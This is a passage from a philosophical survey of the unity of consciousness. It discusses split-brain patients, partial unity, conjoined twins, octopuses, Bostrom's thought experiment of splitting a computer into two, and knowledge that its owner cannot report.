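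The results fit this account but do not test it very severely. They include brains with none, a tenth and more than half of the corpus callosum, and the theory's sudden change would have to happen somewhere between none and a tenth. Some earlier patients with a small remnant at the back did have trouble with particular tasks, though most took the tests within a year of surgery. These partial deficits do not look like one mind dividing into two, but they may be better evidence of what a patient can do than of what she experiences.

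### Two streams

On the two-streams model, the patient has two separate streams of consciousness at the same time. Bayne sets out an argument for disunity that goes as follows:

1. The patient experiences "key" and experiences "ring".
2. If these experiences were phenomenally unified, she would have an experience of "key" and "ring" together.
3. She has no such experience.
4. Therefore, the two experiences are not phenomenally unified.

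The second premise requires only that she experience both parts of the compound word together, not that she read the word, which takes more than seeing its parts. Someone could deny the third premise by saying that she has the joint experience but cannot report it, as Bayne and Chalmers once suggested. But unlike Sperling's participants, she does not say that she saw more than she could name.

The main difficulty for the two-streams model is that the operation leaves too much connected. When a dot appears to move across the midline, the experience of its movement draws on both sides of the visual field. Separate streams cannot share a single experience, so the model needs two experiences of the movement, one in each stream. It needs many more such duplicates to explain everyday behavior. For example, the patient presumably walks around the furniture without conflict because each hemisphere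 sees much the same room.

Bayne doubts that one subject can have two exactly similar experiences at one time. If you had two identical experiences of a red light, and only one was unified with your experience of hearing a bell, you could not tell by introspection which one it was, or even that there were two. Yet phenomenal unity is supposed to affect what experience is like. His way of counting experiences also rules out duplicates in a single subject.

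Bayne's objection is less damaging than it looks. One could count experiences by the brain events that produce them, which would make duplicates distinct experiences. And if there are two subjects, duplicates are no more mysterious than two people seeing the same sofa. The objection therefore applies mainly to the view that a single subject has two streams, which most two-streams theorists want to defend.

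He also argues that duplicate perceptions would not be enough to explain ordinary behavior, because two streams would differ in their thoughts, feelings and intentions, and these differences should lead to conflict. Whether they would depends on how large the differences are. Two hemispheres with the same memories, the same body and partly shared emotions may seldom have conflicting intentions.

### One stream that switches sides

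Bayne's own proposal, the switch model, comes from the psychologist Jerre Levy. She and her colleagues joined the left half of one face to the right half of another and flashed the result at split-brain patients, with the join at the midline of their visual field. On the great majority of trials, patients gave a single answer and the hemisphere that had not answered gave no sign of disagreeing, although one might expect conflicting answers if each hemisphere saw a different face. Patients usually went by the right half when naming the face and the left half when matching its appearance.

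Levy first thought that each hemisphere had seen its own face. She later decided that only one hemisphere was conscious of a face at any moment, and that changing the task moved consciousness from one side to the other. On this model, the patient in the key-ring experiment is conscious of "ring" when she speaks and of "key" when she points. Rapid switching makes it look as if she experiences both at once, but she never does, so she has no simultaneous experiences that fail to be unified.

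An experiment by Teng and Sperry with six split-brain patients also supports this view. The patients could report letters or digits shown on either side alone, but missed many of them when they appeared on both sides at once. The systems below the cortex that the two hemispheres share might explain how attention could move consciousness between them.

Healthy people give responses similar to those of split-brain patients. When experimenters hid the join between two half-faces behind a white strip and showed the image for a tenth of a second, people saw one complete face. Their answers tended to match the right half when they spoke and the left half when they used their left hand. Bayne thinks this shows that visual experience can switch between hemispheres even in an undivided brain.

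The model does not easily explain why patients fail to notice the switching. If TJ's one stream of consciousness includes the feel of an object in her left hand and then moves to the hemisphere that speaks, we might expect her to say that she felt something a moment ago, but she says that she feels nothing. Bayne points out that people with brain damage are often unaware of what they have lost. In one experiment, patients who neglected everything on their left imagined standing in the cathedral square in Milan and described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined facing the other way, they described the buildings they had just left out, and the inconsistency did not trouble them. The comparison makes it plausible that a split-brain patient could fail to notice a switch, but it does not show that any switch takes place.

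The model is also hard to reconcile with patients who can detect things anywhere in the visual field, unless detection relies on the shared systems and only recognition switches. Attention is not entirely shared, since Luck and colleagues (1989) found that the two hemispheres of split-brain patients could search a display independently. This is surprising if only one hemisphere is conscious of the display at a time.

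### Unity that depends on the situation

Some philosophers, including Charles Marks and Michael Tye, hold that a split-brain patient normally has one stream of consciousness and has two only during experiments. This explains both her ordinary life and her odd behavior in the laboratory. But the same nerve fibres are cut in both settings, and it is not obvious how sitting in front of a screen could divide her consciousness. The experiment may be mentally demanding, but demanding tasks, such as mental arithmetic in a noisy room, do not divide other people's consciousness.

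Susan Hurley's view may explain why a patient's consciousness could be unified in daily life but divided in experiments. She held that consciousness is unified by loops of cause and effect centred on an organism, which can include its movements and surroundings as well as its brain. A patient in her kitchen moves her eyes, so each hemisphere soon receives what the other has seen, and what one hand does changes what both hemispheres perceive. An experimenter breaks these loops by keeping the patient's gaze fixed and flashing a word for an instant. Adrian Downey and Peter Godfrey-Smith have also explored how a patient's unity might vary with the situation.

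The increase in coupling when patients watch films fits Hurley's view but only weakly supports it, because a film would also coordinate the brains of two separate viewers. Her defenders need to explain why loops through the world unify one patient's experiences but not those of two dancers, who constantly respond to each other's movements. They might appeal to the shared body, or to how fast and dense the loops are, but it remains unclear which loops would qualify.

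### Layers of experience and unity of action

*A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness (2025)* proposes that experience has local and global layers. The patient consciously perceives each of two stimuli but cannot tell whether they are the same, so unity has broken down in a local layer. Her experiences on the left and the right are still unified in the global layers. The main support for this is the attentional abilities that survive the operation.

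The proposal has an advantage over views that only count the patient as one agent or one subject, because it offers an account of how the experiences themselves could be unified. It would explain why a patient might have a single impression of a scene and yet be unable to compare two shapes within it. But one shared system of attention could direct two streams of experience, just as one lighting operator can direct the gaze of a thousand people in a theatre. Coordination alone therefore does not show that the patient has a global experience containing both sides, and the model needs some further reason to think so.

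Schechter discusses the evidence for shared control of movement in "Action unity of consciousness" (abstract in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, 2025). Two kinds of dissociation in patients' behavior first suggested that they had two streams of consciousness, and one kind tends to become rarer and milder over time. She argues that if shared information about movement unified consciousness, this unity would be very different from the familiar kinds. She proposes a new relation of this kind that might survive the surgery, then asks whether it is really a unity of consciousness.

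The same question applies to Pinto's conclusion. Two experiences might each be able to guide the same hand without any one subject having them together. If the experiences of "key" and "ring" are unified only in this way, the patient may be one agent with two streams of consciousness.

### From streams to subjects

In a 1971 paper, Nagel considered several ways of counting the minds in a split-brain patient. He rejected the idea that the right hemisphere has no mind, because its responses are too purposeful and intelligible. He thought the idea of two complete minds did not fit with how well patients coped in daily life. A single mind with dissociated contents would have simultaneous experiences that were not unified, and Nagel could not make sense of what that would be like. He thought it arbitrary to say that a second mind appeared only during experiments, since nothing in the brain had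 changed to produce one.

Nagel concluded that there is no whole number of minds that these patients have. He thought our ordinary idea of a single mind assumes a degree of integration that healthy people have and split-brain patients have only in part, so the question of how many minds they have may have no answer, rather than a fractional one. He added that healthy people are also integrated only to a degree, and that the simple unity we ascribe to ourselves may be partly an illusion. He argued by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his reasons for rejecting each alternative. On the switching account that Bayne defends, for example, the patient has one conscious mind without the dissociated contents that puzzled Nagel.

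Roland Puccetti counted two subjects and thought there were two before the operation as well. The idea predates the surgery. Schechter describes how the physician Arthur Wigan argued in 1844 that everyone has two minds, partly because people who had lost almost a whole hemisphere carried on reasonably well. The reasoning is that if one hemisphere is enough for a mind, two hemispheres are enough for two minds.

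The inference is weak, because what one hemisphere could do alone does not establish what two do when millions of fibres connect them. Half of a large flatworm may survive as a worm, but an undivided flatworm is still one worm. Someone can avoid this part of Puccetti's view by holding that surgery creates a second subject, but she then has to say whether either of the two is the person who existed before the surgery.

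Marks held that a split-brain patient is one subject, though he allowed that she has two streams of consciousness during experiments. On his view, dividing someone's consciousness for an hour does not create a second subject. He could appeal to what the hemispheres share outside the laboratory, including a body, a past and a way of life. His view also fits the way everyone treats each patient as one person. But the streams are the best evidence we have about which experiences belong to which subject, so Marks needs a further argument that sharing a body and a history matters more.

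### Schechter's two minds in one person

Schechter argues that each hemisphere of a split-brain patient is associated with its own perspective, intentional agency and mind, but that the patient is still one person. Her case for two minds rests on how the hemispheres affect each other. Within one mind, states interact directly. For example, a woman who remembers that the shop shuts at six and sees that it is half past five hurries without having to tell herself the time aloud.

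Much of the influence between the hemispheres runs through action and perception. In Joe's guessing game, the left hand has to point and the speaking hemisphere has to see where. If one hemisphere causes a frown at a wrong answer and the other feels the frown and corrects itself, they are interacting as two people playing cards do. A similar reason supports counting the two translators on the telephone as two subjects.

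The obvious objection to Schechter's argument for two minds is that connections below the cortex let the hemispheres affect each other directly, through shared emotion, attention and some spatial vision. She considers whether the two minds might therefore not be wholly separate. A defender of one mind can ask how much direct interaction would defeat her argument. BT's centimetre of fibres presumably allows enough. If information passing below the cortex explains the results that Pinto's group reported, it is unclear whether that interaction would also be enough.

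Schechter bases her argument that a split-brain patient is one person on self-consciousness. Neither hemisphere can distinguish itself from the other as a separate thinker, and each takes the whole patient to be itself. Conjoined twins, by contrast, can each think "my sister is hungry and I am not". Schechter holds that being a person requires the kind of self-consciousness involved in dealing with other people, such as making promises and answering for what one has done. The hemispheres can do this only together, as the one human being whom other people know.

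A critic could say that failing to notice someone is no evidence that she isn't there. Schechter can agree, because she thinks there is a second thinker. On her view, the hemispheres lack something a thinker needs to be a person in her own right. But this leaves open the uncomfortable possibility that one hemisphere's thinker could be in pain while the speaking one felt nothing. A doctor who asked the one person whether she was in pain would then hear "no".

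### Which verdicts would refute the unity thesis

Among the verdicts in the table, only those that give a single subject two simultaneous streams would refute the unity thesis.

| Verdict on the patient | Simultaneous streams | Subjects | Does it refute the thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right hemisphere is unconscious | One | One | No |
| Consciousness switches sides | One | One | No |
| Puccetti's view | Two | Two | No |
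| Marks's view | Two, in experiments | One | Yes |
| Schechter's view | Two | Two thinkers, one person | Only if the subject is the person |
| Nagel's view | No definite number | No whole number | It leaves the thesis without a clear application |

The thesis would hold under the layered model if the global layer unifies every experience on the left with every experience on the right. Action unity would not be enough to make the thesis true, because the thesis is about having experiences together, not using them together. If a patient's consciousness is only partly unified, so that two experiences are each joined to a third but not to each other, the thesis is false of her as long as she is one subject.

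One patient of the kind Marks describes would refute the strict form of the thesis, but not Bayne's biological version.

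## Partial unity, shared experiences and numbers that are not whole

Suppose someone has three experiences at once, E1, E2 and E3. E1 and E2 are each phenomenally unified with E3 but not with each other. This is partial unity, and it is possible only if phenomenal unity, unlike subsumption, is not transitive. "Next door to" is also not transitive, since in a row of three houses the outer two are each next door to the middle one but not to each other.

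Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, describes an experiment in which a mildly pornographic picture reached only the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient. Both sides of the patient showed embarrassment, but the side that controls speech could not say why. Perhaps there was a single feeling of embarrassment, produced below the cortex. This feeling could have been unified with the sight of the picture and also with the speaking side's thoughts, although nobody experienced the sight and the thoughts together.

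Strictly speaking, the patient would be conscious without having a stream of consciousness. The embarrassment and the sight of the picture do not form a stream, because the embarrassment is also unified with the thoughts. The three together do not form one either, because the sight and the thoughts are not unified. We could relax the definition of a stream and count two overlapping streams, or one stream with a gap, but neither choice would change which experiences are unified with which.

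Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, calls this structure weak unity, in which each state is unified with some other state but not necessarily with every other. Lockwood points out that two completely separate streams would also fit this description. On his corrected definition, a chain of experiences, each unified with the next, must connect any two experiences.

### Reasons to take partial unity seriously

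Lockwood came to the idea of partial unity by trying to imagine being conscious while a surgeon cut his corpus callosum one fibre at a time. He assumed that he would start with one unified consciousness and end with two separate ones, and he wanted to know what could come in between. If unity is all or nothing, cutting a single fibre must turn one consciousness into two, as Koch accepts. Partial unity allows a gradual change, in which the relations between particular experiences fail one after another. Lockwood later suspected that even a complete cut might leave some partial unity, because the structures below the cortex remain connected.

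The argument shows that partial unity would be a useful idea, but not that it ever occurs. Gradual causes can have sudden effects, as when someone adds books to a shelf one at a time until the shelf collapses.

Hurley adds that some patients might lose only a few abilities after a surgeon cuts a very small part of the corpus callosum. If two experiences in such a patient are not unified with each other, it seems excessive to divide all her other experiences into two streams. With partial unity, only the affected experiences would lack unity.

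Hurley's main example comes from experiments by Justine Sergent, who flashed a different digit to each hemisphere of three split-brain patients. The patients could not tell whether the digits were the same or different, but they could easily tell which was higher. This is odd, because two digits must be different if one is higher. Hurley then imagines a patient who consciously sees a 6 on the left and a 7 on the right, and is also conscious that the digit on the right is higher. The patient's awareness of the comparison might be unified with seeing the 6 and with seeing the 7, even though she does not see the two digits together.

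Sergent's results are weak support for this. Marcel (1994), in *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?*, notes that two of the patients could not point to or draw the digit on the left, so they may not have been conscious of it. He also reports that Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga failed to replicate the findings. These researchers realized that someone who sees only one digit can get almost 80 percent of the comparisons right by guessing that the other digit is higher if the one she sees is 4 or less, and lower if it is 6 or more. Patients who followed this strategy scored about 80 percent, and they fell to chance when the experimenters chose digits that made it useless. Sergent had not ruled out this strategy. Hurley's example is therefore best treated as a thought experiment, which is how she presents it.

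### Whether anyone could imagine it

Lockwood defended partial unity in print but was not wholly persuaded that it makes sense. He could not imagine being a partially unified subject, unless it was like being his "own absent-minded self, only more so". Marcel could not imagine it either. Both face the usual difficulty with imagining disunity, which is that anyone who imagines experiences E1 and E2 at once imagines them together.

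Elizabeth Schechter replied in *Partial Unity of Consciousness* (2014) that the same objection would rule out two streams, since nobody can imagine having two streams at once either. At best, we can imagine one and then the other, and most philosophers don't conclude that one body could not have two. We can imagine a partially unified patient in the same way, by first imagining embarrassment with the sight of the picture, and then embarrassment with puzzled thoughts about why the experimenter is smiling.

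An opponent could object that imagining two streams in turn covers every experience in them, while imagining the partially unified patient in two steps leaves out the fact that the embarrassment is the same one both times. But this fact would make no difference to how either combination feels, so we should not expect imagination to reveal it. Schechter's reply therefore succeeds against the objection from imagination, but it also makes it harder to say what separates partial unity from two streams that happen to contain similar feelings.

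### One shared experience or two alike

The main alternative to partial unity is duplication. On this account, the patient has two feelings of embarrassment that are exactly alike, one unified with the sight of the picture and the other with the thoughts. There are then two ordinary streams, and unity is transitive after all.

Hurley argues that introspection cannot tell us which account is right. Someone who attends to her embarrassment may learn what it is like, but not whether there is another feeling just like it elsewhere. If there are two, nobody has both together, so nobody can compare them. Thoughts about oneself do not help either, because two thinkers could each think "I am the one and only Susan Hurley, and I am embarrassed", and the content of these thoughts would not show that there were two thinkers rather than one. Hurley calls this the "just more content" argument and develops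 it from Bernard Williams's discussion of Descartes.

Hurley concludes that either something outside the contents of consciousness determines whether the feeling is shared, or nothing does. If nothing does, the indeterminacy goes further than Nagel's doubt that split-brain patients have a whole number of minds. She suggests that there may also be no fact about how many experiences of embarrassment there are, and so no fact about whether the patient's consciousness is partially unified.

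Lockwood looks for the missing fact in the brain. He thinks unity depends on whatever physically underlies consciousness. If a single process below the cortex produces embarrassment and affects both hemispheres, it is natural to say that the hemispheres share one feeling. Hurley objects that the structure of experience may not match the structure of the brain, since a single connected region could support two experiences with the same content. She also imagines someone born without a corpus callosum who has always passed information between the hemispheres through outward movements. That person's consciousness may be unified even though the connection runs partly outside the head. Lockwood answers that conjoined twins might then come to share a consciousness just by being close together, which he finds absurd. But he grants that the evidence about embarrassment fits two separate feelings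 as well as one shared feeling.

Evidence could still favour one account, though duplication is easier to confirm than sharing. If an experimenter could calm the embarrassment on one side without changing it on the other, there would have to be two feelings. If every change affected both sides equally, that would be some evidence of a single feeling, but two feelings with a common cause could also change together.

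The difference could matter morally. If E3 is a pain, duplication means two pains and partial unity means one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two separate brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would not add any pain to the world. Nor could anyone cause new pain if the universe is infinite, because every possible human brain state would almost certainly exist somewhere already. His argument is a reason to count exactly similar experiences separately when they occur in different brains, but it does not settle how many there are when two hemispheres share one brainstem.

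### Whether one experience can have two subjects

Schechter later argued against partial unity in split-brain patients because she thinks each hemisphere has its own perspective. If the sight of the picture belongs to one perspective and the puzzled thoughts to another, embarrassment unified with both would be a single experience with two subjects. This seems impossible if every experience belongs to one particular subject.

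A defender of partial unity can reply that subjects may overlap. Two bus routes can share a single stretch of road and still be two routes. If subjects have experiences in the way that routes have stretches of road, two subjects might share an experience. The comparison is imperfect, because a stretch of road could exist without any bus route, while an experience presumably could not exist without a subject. But the argument against overlap requires the stronger claim that an experience must have exactly one subject.

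On Bayne's way of counting experiences, two subjects can never have the same one, because he identifies an experience partly by who has it.

In *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*, Salisbury (2023) thinks that philosophers have neglected partial unity because it is counterintuitive, not because there is strong evidence against it. On her interpretation, a partially unified organism does not always have a definite whole number of minds. She suggests that how many we count depends on our purposes. Counting a patient as two may help us imagine each hemisphere's perspective, while counting the patient as one may be more useful in another context.

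### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian sisters joined at the head. A bridge of neural tissue connects their thalami, the structures through which most sensory information passes on its way to the cortex. They may be a real case of two people who share some experiences.

The clinical evidence shows that the brains of the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana are connected, and suggests that sensory signals cross between them. Susan Dominus's article *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011) reports that when the twins were very young, their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes and flashed a light in Tatiana's. Electrodes on Krista's scalp recorded a response from her visual cortex. This is a journalist's account of a clinical test, not a controlled study, and the response does not prove that Krista saw anything.

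The family's reports are more striking and harder to evaluate. Relatives told Dominus that one girl could tell what the other was looking at. They also said that Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and that Tatiana had tried to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. People who live with the twins have seen far more of their behavior than any researcher, but they may remember the successes better than the failures. The girls might also have been picking up cues from each other's movements.

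Even if all the reports are accurate, they don't establish that the twins share an experience. The ketchup Krista eats might cause one taste experience in her and a separate, similar one in Tatiana. Their different reactions are some evidence for this. If pleasantness is part of Krista's experience of the taste and disgust is part of Tatiana's, they do not have the same experience. Someone who thinks they do would have to treat the taste as separate from the liking and disliking.

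In *A case of shared consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that practical tests cannot directly show whether the twins share experiences. He argues that they probably do, because the brain processes the content of an experience locally. If one region produces a sensation and is suitably connected to both twins' brains, there is little reason to think the sensation occurs twice. But if the thalamus only relays signals and each girl's own cortex produces the experience, each twin is more likely to have her own sensation.

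Almost everyone who has met the twins counts two subjects, since they have different tastes and talk to each other. If they do share a sensation, E3, it could be unified with both Krista's thoughts and Tatiana's, even though Krista's thoughts are not unified with Tatiana's. This is the same pattern as in partial unity, but it would not refute the unity thesis, because all of each twin's experiences could still be unified with one another.

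### The octopus

The common octopus has about 500 million neurons, and more than half of them are in its arms. An arm can grasp and explore with little detailed instruction from the brain, and even a severed arm will pull away from something harmful. In *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (2017), Sidney Carls-Diamante argues that if octopuses are conscious, their consciousness may not be unified. Her reasons are that the main parts of their nervous system work with considerable independence, the connections between those parts carry relatively little information, and the brain represents the body's position in less detail than a vertebrate's brain usually does.

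These features are compatible with several ways of counting subjects. The brain may be the only conscious part, in which case the arms' behavior is more like a skilled reflex. If each arm also has its own separate stream, there could be as many as nine subjects. Or there might be partial unity, in which an experience in the brain is unified with an experience in each arm, but no arm's experience is unified with another's.

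Later experiments suggest that the brain has more control over the arms than the anatomy might imply. Tamar Gutnick and colleagues (2011) trained octopuses to reach one arm through a tube into a clear maze, where they had to use their eyes to choose the compartment with food. In 2020 they reported that octopuses could also learn to guide an arm through a maze they could not see, using information from the arm itself. The results show that information passes in both directions between the brain and the arms, but they do not show that the animal has sensations from the arm and the eyes together.

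Carls-Diamante returned to the subject in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) and considered whether an arm could support consciousness of its own. A severed arm's withdrawal is much weaker evidence of consciousness than the abilities of a split-brain patient's right hemisphere, which can recognize pictures and respond to them emotionally. Without better evidence that the arms have experiences, the octopus illustrates how a partially unified animal might be built but gives us little reason to believe that one exists.

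### Composite minds and indiscrete persons

Nagel worried that if we count two minds in a split-brain patient, we may have to count two in everyone, and then several in each hemisphere. He took this as a reason not to count two in the patient. The philosopher Luke Roelofs accepts the larger count. Roelofs's view, set out in an essay for iCog, a cognitive science research network, is that each hemisphere is conscious and that the whole brain is also conscious, because of the hemispheres' consciousness and the relations between them. These relations unify the whole well in a healthy person and less well in split-brain experiments.

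On this view, we should not add up the subjects and get three, just as someone who buys a left shoe and a right shoe has not bought a third thing, the pair. We don't worry about whether a brain is one thing or several billion neurons, and the essay proposes that we worry just as little about how many people a split-brain patient is. How many there are is then partly a question about words.

Many philosophers find this hard to accept, and some theories forbid one conscious being from containing another. The iCog essay treats the resistance as a fact about human psychology that we should try to understand and overcome. But there is also a substantive objection. Suppose one hemisphere feels a pain that the other does not. Someone deciding whether to give the patient an anaesthetic needs to know whether the whole person is in pain, and "it depends how you describe it" seems a poor answer. Roelofs's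 view needs an account of which of the parts' experiences the whole has.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson defend a different kind of indeterminacy in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (2023). Their example comes from Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, in which a spaceship's artificial mind also operates through many human bodies. The bodies could exchange so much information that they are on the borderline between one mind spread over many places and a group of individuals in close contact. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that such a system might be neither definitely one person nor definitely many. When information passes from one body to another, it may be unclear whether the system is introspecting or its members are communicating.

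A ridge with two low summits may likewise be neither clearly one hill nor clearly two, even to someone who knows its exact shape. The comparison works well for agents and persons, which we identify partly by how closely their plans and memories fit together, but it is less convincing for subjects. We may accept that it is indefinite how many people made a decision, but it is harder to believe that it is indefinite whether the one who feels a pain also hears a telephone. A defender of the comparison could say that we find this hard to believe because we assume all consciousness has the sharp boundaries that our own seems to have.

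### Splitting one computer into two

Bostrom argues that the number of exactly similar experiences may be a fraction. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a powerful enough computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a program for a mind and its simulated surroundings, and then divides it as follows:

1. Electrical signals pass along each wire as the program runs.
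2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation along the plane.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart, adjusting the power so that each has the original current and voltage.

We divide the computer's other components in the same way. We started with one computer and end with two running the same program, and so, by Bostrom's earlier argument, with two streams of experience that are exactly alike. Bostrom concludes that the second stream appeared when we inserted the insulation, since imagining a plane cannot have created it, and moving two already independent computers apart should not have done so either. Before the insulation was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards the halves can work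 independently, and would do different things given different inputs.

We can also make step 3 gradual. One way is to duplicate more and more of the circuitry. Duplicating a single logic gate creates no experience, because one gate does too little, but once the separate section is large enough to have produced an experience by itself, part of the stream occurs twice. Bostrom finds this relatively unproblematic. The other way is to start with insulation so thin that signals always get through, and thicken it until none do. In between, a signal crosses with some probability. Bostrom argues that in some cases involving such unreliable components, there is more than one experience but fewer than two. The quantity of experience would be fractional, but its character would stay the same, without becoming fainter or less detailed.

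One objection is that the insulation changes nothing that actually happens. No current was crossing the plane before we inserted the insulation, so the same signals pass through the same places afterwards. The insulation changes only what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Many people think that whether an experience occurs should depend on what a system does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, ask whether the insulation is needed, since the top and bottom halves of each wire already seem to go through the right sequence of states. If that is enough for two streams, there were two from the beginning, and we could perhaps find many more by imagining further planes.

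Bostrom can answer that running a program requires the right dispositions as well as the right sequence of states, and that the halves have no separate dispositions until something insulates them from each other. This stops the streams from multiplying only if experience depends on unused dispositions. Some theories accept that it does, such as integrated information theory, on which even the inactive parts of a system can affect its consciousness.

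*The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) describes a computer that runs on water. A switch can slice every channel and gate in half, producing two identical computers, and then rejoin them. If the number of experiences doubles with every slice, someone could repeatedly create and remove a second stream of pain without adding any matter to the system. One could accept this result, or take it as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough for experience.

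Even if Bostrom's argument succeeds, it does not follow that there could be one and a half subjects. He sets aside questions of personal identity and allows that one person might have two exactly similar experiences at once. To infer a fraction of a subject from a fraction of an experience, we would also have to count subjects by their streams of consciousness.

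## Knowledge that its owner cannot reach

Nobody can observe another person's experiences directly, so it is hard to count subjects by their streams of consciousness. Knowledge is easier to detect, because it affects what people do. Sometimes people act on information that they cannot report, and it can then seem that someone else in the same body must have it. One could argue this way about an amnesic patient's skills, or about the memorizing man's Chinese. The argument goes as follows:

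1. A system, such as a human being, contains knowledge that guides intelligent behaviour.
2. The person cannot report this knowledge or reason with it.
3. Knowledge must belong to some subject.
4. Therefore, a second subject has the knowledge.

The conclusion does not follow, because the knowledge might belong to the person who cannot report it. To rule this out, we would have to assume that subjects can report or reason with everything they know.

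Whether knowledge must belong to a subject depends on what "knowledge" means. If it means only stored information that affects behaviour, a thermostat has some, and that knowledge need not belong to a subject. If it means what a woman has when she knows her mother's maiden name, knowledge plausibly needs a subject. But then skilful behaviour alone doesn't show that a body contains knowledge its owner cannot report.

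### Rules of grammar

An English speaker who hears "The child seems sleeping" understands it and notices at once that something is wrong, but she may have no idea which rule it breaks. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) suggests that such judgements depend on psychological states that store information about the speaker's grammar. The speaker has no experience of the rule itself. To keep the example simple, Stich assumes that speakers store the rules of grammar one by one, though he doubts that they do.

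He calls these states "subdoxastic". They help to cause beliefs but are not themselves beliefs, and they lack two features that beliefs normally have. People can become conscious of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs combine freely, so that almost any belief, together with suitable others, can lead to almost any further belief. For example, suppose a speaker's brain uses a rule r to process English, and she comes to believe that if r is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believed r, she would probably conclude that Chomsky was mistaken. Merely having r stored in her brain will not lead her to that conclusion.

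Vision relies on subdoxastic states too. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. People saw no depth when the copies were identical, but when he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part appeared to be in front of the rest or behind it. They could report the depth, but not the mismatch between the two images that produced it. As Stich points out, someone who learned about the mismatch from an instrument could use that belief in all sorts of reasoning. The state in their visual system, by contrast, leads only to a narrow range of beliefs, mainly about depth.

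E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but could not say why. It is less clear here that the men lacked access to the information, because some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked. Stich thinks that such a question would have produced a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind a belief she already had. He thinks this because the men's information about the pupils was isolated from their other beliefs. A man who believed that the girl's earlobes were also larger in the retouched photograph would probably not have concluded that several of her features were larger.

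The philosopher Gilbert Harman counts more states as beliefs than Stich does. He thinks that perception involves inference from the stimulation of the retina, and that perceivers believe whatever they use as data for inference. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but denies that only beliefs can take part in it. Neither view gives us a reason to posit a second subject. On Harman's view, the perceiver herself has many beliefs that she cannot report. We don't need to find another believer if Stich is right either, because the states involved in processing grammar and depth are then not beliefs.

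A state can also have one of the two features that Stich uses to identify beliefs without having the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on the Brains blog with the same title as his article, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax is true but is not disposed to infer anything from it. This makes it harder to say exactly which states are beliefs, but it is no reason to think that there is a second subject in her who knows the grammar.

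### Skills without memories and sight without seeing

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, known in scientific papers as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could form hardly any new memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror, which is difficult because some movements appear reversed. He improved over three days, although he did not remember having tried the task before.

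H.M. learned to draw in a mirror but could not remember the previous day's practice. The skill is different from a memory of practising, and anyone who learns mirror drawing acquires a skill that she cannot fully put into words. Nothing about H.M.'s drawing suggests that some part of him, or anyone else in his body, remembered the practice. The memory barriers that people with dissociative identity disorder report are different, because one alter may describe events that another says she has forgotten. H.M.'s skill was also not unconscious in every respect, since he could presumably see the star and feel the pencil while he drew.

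In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), Elga and Rayo give everyday examples of information that people can use but can't readily state. Many people can't say straight away whether they loop the lace around their right thumb when they tie their shoes. To find out, they have to tie a shoe or imagine tying one. Cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but most would say that they steer right.

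One clinical example is D.F., a patient with visual agnosia, which impairs the recognition of objects and shapes. When experimenters showed her an angled slot, she was very poor at describing the angle or showing it with her hand. But when they asked her to post a card through the slot, she turned the card correctly as she reached. The psychologists Mel Goodale and David Milner wrote that she seemed completely unaware of the visual cues that guided her. She could use the angle to guide her reach, but she could not report it and apparently had no experience of it.

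Patients with blindsight can guess correctly about things they say they do not see. Bitter (2010), in *The Dissociation of Consciousness*, attributes this to a visual pathway through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, that still works after damage to the visual cortex. Blindsight patients generally do not act unprompted on what they say they do not see, which is some evidence against a second subject that sees the object and helps the patient guess. If such a subject saw a glass of water and was thirsty, we might expect the patient's hand to reach for it. Some researchers suspect that these patients have faint visual experiences that they hesitate to call seeing, in which case the experiences could easily belong to the patients rather than to a second subject.

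Involuntary movements might reveal knowledge that people cannot express in words. In one experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with a Ouija board and in speech. When they thought they were only guessing, their Ouija answers were substantially accurate, while their spoken answers were close to chance. But when other researchers replaced the board with a hand-held pendulum, people's answers were at about chance level with both the pendulum and speech. Even if the Ouija result is genuine, it may show only that a memory can influence the hand without being available for speech. If a second subject knew the answers, it should be able to do more with them than move a pointer to "yes" or "no".

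### A name on the tip of the tongue

Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and insists that he knows, but he cannot come up with her name.

Jack has the characteristic feeling that he knows the name. People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often say which letter it begins with, so the feeling is not always an illusion. But we have no reason to think that someone else inside Jack knows who lives in 23-H and is keeping it from him. If the name occurs to him ten minutes later in the lift, we say that he has remembered it.

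Information can be available for one purpose and not another because of how it is organized. Elga and Rayo compare an ordinary telephone directory with one that lists the same entries in order of number. Only the second lets someone quickly find out whose number is 545-3899. They also ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most readers know how to spell "dreamt", yet many need time to find the answer. On Elga and Rayo's view, once the reader solves the puzzle, information they already had becomes available for a new purpose.

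### One believer with fragmented beliefs

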